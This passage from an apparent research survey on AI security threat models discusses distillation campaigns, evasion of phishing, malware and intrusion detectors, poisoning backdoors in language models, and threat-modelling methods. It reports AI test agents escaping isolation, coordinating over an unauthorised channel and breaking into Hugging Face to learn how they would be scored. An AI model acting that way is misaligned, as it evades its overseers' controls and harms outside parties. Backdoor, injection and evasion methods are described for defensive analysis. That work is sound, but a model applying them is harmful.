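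Most of these prompts were simple. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive. The attackers put their effort into organisation. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The OpenAI campaign was more technical. The operators manipulated the models into repeating hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Xakep reports that OpenAI afterwards stopped users from submitting encrypted reasoning taken from other people's conversations. That weakness was in how the product handled data, so a study of the model alone would have missed it.

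All these figures come from companies with an interest in the subject. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that Google's report is a self-assessment, casting Google as both victim and hero. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms, but its statement does not include the underlying data. The number of exchanges also indicates only how hard the copiers tried, not how much of a rival model's ability came from Claude.

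US government agencies have since made the same accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation. It is also unclear whether the copying is illegal. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

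Such a record can go out of date quickly, as more recent figures show. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports that attacks in the company's own tests recovered a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The attacks were automated, and a determined outsider may find a method that OpenAI's testers did not try.

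According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI also said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace of this activity had risen sharply over the summer. The rise may be real, but better detection would also uncover more accounts. If the detection rate goes from 10% to 30%, the number of accounts found triples even when the number of attackers stays the same. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, since one campaign can use thousands of accounts.

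### AI agents as attackers

In all these cases, a person or company decided to attack, but in July 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

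Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

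The evidence for this incident is unusually detailed because OpenAI had stored the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. However, the investigators' data left out a small part of the relevant activity, and there was so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

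The attack doesn't fit the claim that real attackers use simple methods. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws over several days and shared the work among themselves. But they attacked ordinary software, where critics of the research papers say a system's weak points often lie, and did not need to fool or copy a machine-learning model.

The incident also shows how long an attack can go unnoticed. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw instances of such access later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first access and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that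 the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI overlooked these on its own machines, even with records of what the agents were doing, so organisations with poorer records probably overlook more.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs would reduce the number of unreported incidents but would still miss any that nobody noticed.

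A threat model's list of attackers can therefore no longer contain only people. Security specialists had already warned that a language model can become a threat if it follows a stranger's instructions, but no stranger instructed the agents in July. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored. A list of only the people who might profit from breaking into Hugging Face would have left these agents out.

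## Experiments on deployed systems under realistic limits

Attackers may avoid gradient-based methods because these fail against real products, or because something easier works. Records of attacks can't show which explanation is right, since they don't show whether an unreported attack would work. Researchers can find out by attacking a real system, or a close copy of one, under the limits an outsider would face, and measuring how often they succeed.

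Whether an attack on a deployed system is practical depends heavily on what the operator has made public. Gmail's malware scanner was open to an attack that critics would call far-fetched, because Google had published one of the scanner's models. The case that such attacks are realistic is much weaker for detectors that organisations run privately inside their own networks. Experiments on language models have overturned the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data.

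### What 320 queries cost

In August and September 2021, security practitioners ran a contest in evading phishing detectors. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page got past seven detectors but looked the same. They couldn't look inside the detectors, but they could submit as many pages as they liked and see how probable each detector thought it was that a page was phishing. A probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion, so a perfect score was 70. The number of queries also counted towards the ranking.

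Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the contest data from the organisers. Four teams reached a perfect score, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed entry and 97% fewer than the fourth.

The entrants rank differently by time spent. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winning team of two made its last submission on day 42, the final day. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase in time, though 84 person-days is seven times 12. Both figures count elapsed days, not hours worked, and the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did, so the difference in effort could be much smaller.

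The winners had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. After seeing that the team then in the lead had used only a few hundred, they relied on their detailed knowledge of web code instead. The contest rules rewarded using few queries, but a phisher would make the same choice only if queries were expensive or likely to attract attention. The fourth-placed team appears to have automated its attack, which probably took little human effort.

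An attacker's cost can be written as

cost = c × q + w × h,

where q is the number of queries, c the price of each, h the hours of work and w the value of an hour. The winners used 9,662 fewer queries than the fourth-placed team. Suppose this took them 40 extra hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000 in all (the contest recorded neither figure). The saving would be worth it only if each query cost more than about 21 cents, or if the extra queries would have got the attacker blocked.

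Attackers in the contest had a realistic amount of knowledge but received generous feedback. The contest detectors showed them a probability, which the commercial detector in Apruzzese and colleagues' other case study does not show to phishers. The contest detectors also never blocked anyone for sending too many queries.

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, studied attackers who get no feedback from the detector. The attacker who needs the fewest resources can change only their own website and knows some of the features that detectors examine. Attackers with more resources can tamper with the detector's preprocessing or with the numbers that enter its model. The researchers tried 12 attacks on 18 detectors that they had built themselves. The attacks that changed only the website lowered performance by 3 to 10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic ones. *SpacePhish*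 calls those detectors immune, but its test found no significant difference (p = 0.22), which does not show that the attacks had no effect.

An effect of a few per cent can still matter to phishers, because they can put up many pages cheaply. They have less reason to spend money on a stronger attack, because a page loses its value once it is on a blocklist. *SpacePhish* cites earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to defeat a phishing detector that runs on the user's computer.

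### Malware in a Gmail attachment

Google researchers tested a live product in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). They had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its slowest malware scanners on all of them. It first compares each file with known malware, then identifies the file's type and routes it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Part of this routing relies on Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If an attacker makes Magika misclassify a malicious PDF, the file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

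Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same parameters as the released version. The researchers confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of their own copy. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to this part of Gmail's scanner.

The researchers measured the size of an attack by how many bytes it changed. They first tested 1,130 files of 113 types, ignoring whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word and ZIP, and allowed only changes that kept a file working. A 90% success rate now required changing 13 bytes, still less than 1% of what Magika reads. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

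These percentages measure how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. To test the whole scanner, Nasr and colleagues used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise. Gmail's other checks restricted the attack. Gmail refuses files whose names mark them as programs, and it appears to send any file with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension and also fool some older file-type checks.

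Gmail delivered the file, and it opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. The file had no extension, so on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it, which would probably reduce the number of victims. The test proves that the attack can get through the complete scanner, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate.

Nasr and colleagues present this as a case where computing gradients is easier for the attacker than the laborious work of hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. This is plausible, but they did not compare the hours each approach takes. They also acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Malware authors can change thousands of bytes as long as the program still works, so a low count shows how fragile the model is but is a poor measure of the effort the attack takes.

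The researchers then looked for a defence. They assumed that Gmail would keep a private version of the model, and that attackers would know how Google trained it, gather similar data and train substitute models to practise their attacks on.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | With 10 changed bytes, success falls to 35% for an attacker with one substitute, but returns to nearly its old level as the attacker trains more |
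| Have the private model read different parts of each file | An attacker with enough substitutes succeeds more than 90% of the time |
| Train the private model on examples of the attack | Attacks larger than those in training nearly always succeed, and accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99% to 97% or lower |
| Scramble each file with a secret key before the model reads it | An attacker with 512 substitutes succeeds 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes |

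Google adopted the last defence for Gmail. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would make the scrambling more thorough, but would also destroy the patterns the model needs to recognise a file.

The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but an attacker could still defeat it by obtaining the key or by sending Gmail a very large number of test files. Nasr and colleagues claim only that Magika should no longer be the weakest part of the scanner, which is a sensible aim for a company that has to set priorities.

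### Why network intrusion detection is different

A network intrusion detector watches an organisation's traffic and alerts its staff to suspected attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that outsiders can't attack such a detector the way researchers do in the laboratory. They first made the argument in 2023 and have since revised it to cover newer research.

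The main point elShehaby and Matrawy make is that an outsider doesn't see the detector's alerts and usually doesn't know which features of the traffic it examines. Even an attacker who knows the features will find many of them hard to change. Some have only two possible values, and others describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't write. Altering a packet may also break the connection or disable the attack it carries. They add that someone with enough control to read the detector's output could try variations until one worked, without computing any gradients.

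They looked through research published since 2022 for attacks that avoid these problems and found three candidates, each with a drawback. In the first, the attacker adds random padding to packets. This requires no knowledge of the detector, but can make the traffic easier to catch. In the second, the attacker infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load, which vary for many other reasons and take a long time to observe. In the third, the attacker trains a substitute detector on intercepted traffic, but the study assumed access to half of the target's training data.

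elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining makes attacks impractical. They built three detectors from a public dataset, retrained them daily and attacked them with full knowledge of the models. Accuracy dropped sharply when they attacked a model using its current gradients. After a day's retraining, the same gradients were out of date and accuracy recovered to over 90%.

This is weak evidence that retraining protects a detector, because the simulated attacker didn't account for retraining. Retraining also hindered the attack on Magika at first, until the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The same method might fail on network traffic, which is harder to alter than a file, but elShehaby and Matrawy didn't try it. They also changed the detector's numerical inputs directly, which they describe as highly impractical for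 an outsider.

Their later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), has a related problem. They tested about 2,200 model configurations and found that small networks with few input features resisted gradient-based attacks best, especially with ReLU, a function commonly applied inside each layer. Under the largest input changes they tried, attacks on their recommended model succeeded less than 30% of the time. Attacks on deeper ReLU models succeeded more than 50% of the time, even after those models were trained on examples of the attacks.

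elShehaby and Matrawy explain the advantage of ReLU by "gradient masking", meaning that the model gives the attack fewer gradients to follow. Sabre, the image defence that Carlini broke, had looked strong for a similar reason. A model that hides its gradients may be just as easy to fool in other ways. All three attack methods in the paper use gradients, while elShehaby and Matrawy consider random padding the most practical attack. They defend their white-box attacker as a deliberately harsh test, but resisting it doesn't show that the model would resist padding.

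ElShehaby and Matrawy's point about access is much better supported than their experiments. It also agrees with the practitioner survey, in which third parties could rarely get a model's parameters. But it holds only while the detector stays private. Magika also ran inside a security system that gives outsiders little feedback, but anyone could download Magika itself. An organisation that uses a published or widely sold detector could be in a similar position. ElShehaby and Matrawy reply that local settings differ so much that an attacker would learn little from a bought copy. Neither of their papers tests this on a detector in use.

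### Poisoning measured in documents

Poisoning research assumes that an attacker can alter a share of the training data that seems especially unrealistic for models that learn from the web, because nobody can rewrite a tenth of the web. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that an outsider could poison a much smaller share, 0.01% of LAION-400M, for about $60. That is about 40,000 of the dataset's 400 million captioned images. The attack works because LAION-400M lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so anyone who later gains control of an address can change what people download from it.

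Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), that text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models.

Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

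One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked reliably at every size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The standard amount of training text for these models is about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. If k poisoned documents have t tokens each and the model has P parameters, the poisoned share is

share = (k × t) / (20 × P).

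The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the data, the share that earlier research had assumed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
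| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

A percentage is therefore the wrong unit for this attack, because it implies that the attacker's work grows with the model, from about 7,100 documents to 154,800, when 250 were enough at every size. The larger model may even be easier to attack, because its developer collects more text from more places, which gives the attacker more opportunities to insert the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution matters little because larger models learn more from each example.

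The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not try to get documents past a developer's data filters or test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much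 simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was far smaller than leading models.

More recent research suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what they want the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a small agent to secretly call a tool when it sees a trigger. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and adding clean data didn't prevent it.

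The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. An agent trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which made it easy to catch. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to hide it. A contractor who writes 50 examples for a company's fine-tuning set probably couldn't carry out this attack.

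Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses the main gap in Souly and colleagues' work by measuring backdoors after pretraining and again after later stages of training. But its tests at the lowest poisoning rates use only one seed per setting, so those results warrant caution.

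Some evidence also suggests that the number of documents needed to poison a model isn't always constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes with its size and over the course of training. Those experiments varied the rate of poisoned text instead of fixing the number of documents, so they don't directly contradict the 250-document result. Defenders shouldn't treat 250 documents as a threshold below which every model is safe and at which any model is compromised.

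An attacker may need even fewer documents if the system looks up information when it answers a question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which adding five malicious documents per question made the system give the attacker's answer over 90% of the time. This attacker only has to put text where the system will search, without influencing training.

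### Part of a production model for $20

Researchers have also extracted exact information from commercial language models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

The attack exploits a language model's final layer, which turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h sets of scores can work out h and then recover the layer, up to a mathematical transformation that leaves the model's answers unchanged. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

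The result shows that customers can learn some of a closed model's parameters, but one layer is far from a working copy. The companies accused of copying commercial models instead collected millions of the models' answers.

### Which complaints survive in each domain

The criticism that threat models are impractical holds up differently in each of these domains.

| Domain | Complaint that survives | Complaint that the experiments weaken |
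|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | Query counts leave out the attacker's time and skill | Evasion requires a powerful attacker |
| Email attachments | Fooling one model is not the same as getting through the whole scanner | White-box access is far-fetched, and gradients are useless in practice |
| Network intrusion | Outsiders can rarely see the detector's features or output | None directly, since the experiments used laboratory models |
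| Training of language models | The main experiments test simple backdoors and stop before a model becomes a product | The attacker must control a large share of the data |
| Paid access to language models | Recovering one layer does not copy the model | Outsiders can't learn exact parameters |

The criticism that threat models give attackers too much access is strongest when the operator keeps both the model and its output private, as with most network detectors, and weakest when the attacker can download the model or add text to its data. The criticism that researchers ignore how much work an attack takes applies even to some of the most realistic experiments, because researchers count queries, bytes or documents but seldom record hours of work.

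An operator can also change whether a threat model is realistic for a particular product. White-box access to Gmail's router was a realistic assumption until Google replaced the public model with a private one, and the same attack now requires a secret key. A threat model should therefore specify which version of the system it describes, and the operator should review it whenever one of the system's models becomes public.

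## How threat-modelling methods perform on a real product

Threat modelling can also be impractical as an engineering activity, if it takes too much work, misses important threats or produces a list that nobody can act on. The most direct evidence on AI products is a small trial in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which applied three methods designed for generative AI to a company's email and reporting product. Each method found only three or four of the nine relevant threat types on a widely used list. Two other approaches analyse the whole system in more depth, but their creators tested them only on their own examples.

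### STRIDE on one email attachment

Most of these methods build on STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced and which is named after six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers draw a data flow diagram, look up which types apply to each element, and ask how each could happen. In the usual version, all six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores. Spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties.

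In the company's product, customers email PDF files and a language model helps to process them. The attachment crosses a trust boundary, so it is a good place to start. The table applies STRIDE to the attachment, its sender and the process that receives it. The last column follows the definitions that *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) adapted to language models.

| Type of threat | Ordinary example | Example involving the language model |
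|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes in a customer's name | The stranger gets the model to prepare that customer's report |
| Tampering | Someone alters the PDF on its way | The sender hides instructions for the model in the PDF |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having sent the file | Nobody logged the model's inputs, so the company can't trace which file misled it |
| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts the attachment | The model reveals another customer's data |
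| Denial of service | Huge files block the queue | A file makes the model do long, expensive computations |
| Elevation of privilege | A flaw in the PDF software lets the sender run code | Hidden instructions make the model use data or tools that the sender can't reach |

The team then decides what to do about each threat and moves on to the next element. The full diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, so a complete pass involves

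10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166 questions.

At five minutes each, that is nearly 14 hours of work before anyone fixes anything, and the team may still miss threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Scandariato and colleagues, who found that STRIDE was relatively time-consuming and that analysts overlooked threats.

The table also shows why STRIDE alone is a weak guide to AI products. Prompt injection fits under tampering or elevation of privilege, but an engineer who has never heard of it has no reason to list it. AI-specific variants therefore add things to look for. In STRIDE-AI, for example, Mauri and Damiani list the assets involved in data collection, training and deployment, and describe how each could fail and which security property, such as integrity or confidentiality, the failure would violate.

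### Catalogues of possible threats

Engineers can also consult a catalogue. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, publishes a shorter list of the ten main risks for products that use language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use this list as a checklist for threat modelling.

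OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on 3 August. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In a September press release, OWASP (2026) said it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a standard for enforcing limits on agents while they run.

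For the new edition, OWASP compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. This improves on expert opinion alone, although it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. The ranking is also general, so a team has to work out from its own system which entries matter. For example, the list includes weaknesses in the databases that some products search for relevant documents, a category that didn't apply to the email and reporting product.

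### Three methods on one company's product

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues looked for methods that would help with this. In June 2025, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 337 candidates. They cut these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, and to eight by reading the full texts. Four of the eight papers dealt with generative AI, and two of those described the same tool, which left three methods:

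- The *AI-as-a-Service framework* sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process. It lists STRIDE threats and possible countermeasures for each group.
- *ADMIn* starts from three places to attack, namely datasets, models and inputs, and gives a set of known attacks for each.
- *ThreatFinderAI* adds items such as prompts and pre-trained models to the data flow diagram. Its software helps to identify threats using outside catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS. Neither of the other methods comes with software.

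The product reads customers' emails and produces market reports tailored to each customer. It runs on Microsoft's Power Platform and uses OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The researchers examined only four processes that use a language model, along with the data flowing in and out of them. The four handle PDF attachments, process validated emails, prepare customer records and write the reports. The researchers left out customer registration and the dashboard.

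The researchers then compared the threats from each method with OWASP's 2025 list, which was current at the time. The table adds each category's rank in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python.

| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Methods that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input text overrides the operator's instructions | 1 | 1 | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
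| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private data | 2 | 2 | All three |
| Supply chain | A third-party model or component is compromised | 3 | 4 | None |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with data or the model | 4 | 5 | All three |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 | None |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than it needs to | 6 | 3 | None |
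| System prompt leakage | The model reveals the operator's hidden instructions | 7 | 8, apparently renamed "hidden context exposure" | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the document search | 8 | 9 | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | 9 | 7 | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | 10 | 6 | All three |

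ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. The new ranking doesn't make the gaps clearly more or less serious, because excessive agency has risen from sixth to third but improper output handling has dropped from fifth to last.

The missing categories matter for this product. The company depends on another company's model, yet none of the methods led the researchers to a supply-chain threat. Using two of the methods, they identified the danger of hidden instructions in an email, but not the danger of giving the model too much power to act on them. A team that follows either method may spend its time filtering emails and never ask whether the model needs access to every customer's records.

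The AI-as-a-Service framework's failure to identify prompt injection is less clear-cut. The framework does include evasion, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or get around the intended processing. That is close to prompt injection. The researchers also counted data poisoning as covered because it fits under tampering, although the framework doesn't name it, and they could have counted prompt injection by the same reasoning. They say they assigned a category only when the match was clear, but a different team might have scored the framework four out of nine.

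The results also give the team little help with setting priorities. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both flagged prompt injection in all four processes, but left the team to work out how an attacker's access to each one differs. Customers write the attachments that enter the first process, while the process that prepares customer records takes its input from the company's own files, so an attacker would first have to get hostile text into those files, perhaps through an earlier email.

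### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the methods and their results, then rated each method on a six-point scale. They answered questions on seven subjects, including whether the method identified important threats, revealed ones they would have missed, and suggested clear countermeasures.

ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on all seven criteria. ADMIn scored lower than the AI-as-a-Service framework on several of them, possibly because the company doesn't train its own models and so had little use for the part of ADMIn about attacking models. All three methods got their lowest ratings for identifying threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too much on the model's output.

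Threat modelling can be useful to a team even when it leaves large gaps. The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable threats to learn about. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't otherwise have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services.

To adopt a method, the developers wanted templates or checklists, a short training session, and a clear owner for each task. They also wanted the results to go into their existing ticketing system. A company could meet most of these requests without new research. A threat such as "prompt injection in PDF processing" could become a ticket with a named developer, a proposed change and a test that shows whether the change works.

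The ratings are weak evidence about the methods. The developers hadn't applied any of them, so their ratings for effort were guesses based on a description. The report they read also showed how many OWASP categories each method covered, which may have made ThreatFinderAI look better before they rated it. The answers came from seven people at one company, so they can't be much more than first impressions, which is how Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues treat them.

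### Coverage of a list and coverage of real threats

The OWASP list is a limited yardstick. A developer who simply copied out its ten headings would cover all of them without looking at the product. ThreatFinderAI may also have had an advantage, because one of its sources is the AI Exchange, another OWASP catalogue. What a company needs to know is how many of its real threats a method finds, and how much of the method's output is worth reading. If F is the set of threats that a method identifies and T the set of threats that are real for the product, these are

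recall = |F ∩ T| / |F ∪ T| when F adds nothing false, and more generally |F ∩ T| / |T|; precision = |F ∩ T| / |F|.

Recall is the share of real threats that the method finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Suppose a product has 20 real threats and a method produces 40 findings, 10 of which are real. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 25%, so the team misses half of the real threats and most of the findings it reviews are false.

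The trial measured neither, because nobody attacked the product to establish which threats were real. It also had no comparison group that used plain STRIDE or only a checklist, so it can't show how much the AI-specific methods add. It covered one product and used methods published in 2024. It is still useful as an outside test, because the people who applied the methods hadn't invented them.

### Modelling the whole system

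Moia and colleagues start from a company's design choices, which they record in a short code. The code states whether the system is in development or operation, what kind of system it is, and seven choices about its data, infrastructure, software libraries, sharing between users, source of prompts, access to outside resources and continued learning. For example, the code for a chatbot on a user's own device contains DI:D because the model runs on the device, and AR:N because it has no access to outside resources. It also records that the chatbot is in operation, learned from public data, uses open-source libraries and takes typed prompts, and that the model isn't shared and doesn't keep learning. A team can fill in the code quickly, and changing one entry shows which threats to reconsider.

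Moia and colleagues applied STRIDE to four scenarios, scored each risk from 0 to 10 with the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and suggested defences. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 for an application in the cloud but 5.0 for the chatbot on a device, where they assumed an attacker would need physical access or malware. In their agent scenario, which is the closest to the email product, an instruction hidden in an email that makes the agent run code scored 7.1.

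Moia and colleagues' analysis includes the supply-chain threats that the three methods in the company trial missed. They don't apply OWASP's labels for excessive agency or system prompt leakage to any risk in the four scenarios, although they do recommend giving agents minimal permissions. They also found that CVSS gives the threat from a dishonest insider the same score whether a company uses its own servers or a cloud provider's, even though more people have access to the cloud provider's.

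*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a method that needs much more information. A team needs a system diagram, a STRIDE analysis of it, a list of attackers' goals, published vulnerabilities similar to each step of an attack, and a cost level for each defence. The team then draws a tree for each goal, showing the steps that lead to it and the defences that could block them.

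Each step gets the part of the CVSS score that measures how easy an attack is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors represent how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user must do something (UI). The score comes from the easiest step if the attacker can choose between several, and from the hardest step if the attacker needs all of them.

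Nagaraja and Bahsi applied this to a representative healthcare assistant. In one path, an attacker first gains control of what reaches the model and then injects a prompt that changes medical advice. Both stages score 3.89 for ease, the highest possible value, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for harm gives a total of 7.5, rounded up. Making every way into the prompt channel harder to use lowers the path's ease score to 1.62, while protecting only the injection stage lowers it to 2.22. Doing both also gives 1.62, so by this measure protecting the injection stage as well adds nothing.

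That result depends on the tree treating control of the prompt channel as a condition for indirect injection as well. In the email product, anyone who can send an attachment can try an indirect injection without stealing an account or intercepting traffic. Stronger logins would do little to stop them, so the drop to 1.62 would be misleading. The scoring rule also ignores the number of steps, so an attack with five easy steps scores the same as an attack with one. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the five-step attack would succeed only about 3% of the time.

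Many of the healthcare assistant's attack paths scored about 7.5 before any defences were added. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and advise using the scores to compare defences, alongside the trees, which show where each path is weak. The trees are probably more useful than the scores because they show when one defence would block several attacks.

| Approach | What the team must supply | Who tested it in the published work |
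|---|---|---|
| The three methods in the company trial | A data flow diagram, redrawn with AI-specific items for ThreatFinderAI | Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, on one company's product |
| Moia and colleagues | A code for the system's stage, use and design choices | Its creators, on four example scenarios |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | A diagram, a threat list, attackers' goals, similar known vulnerabilities and cost levels | Its creators, on one representative healthcare assistant |

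Neither of the two system-level papers reports a trial by an outside team. Moia and colleagues' code would be easier to turn into the kind of template the seven developers wanted. Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees come closer to showing how an attack would reach its goal, but to use them, a small company would need someone who can choose comparable vulnerabilities for every step and defend those choices.

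## Stating the attacker's goals, access and capability for a deployed model

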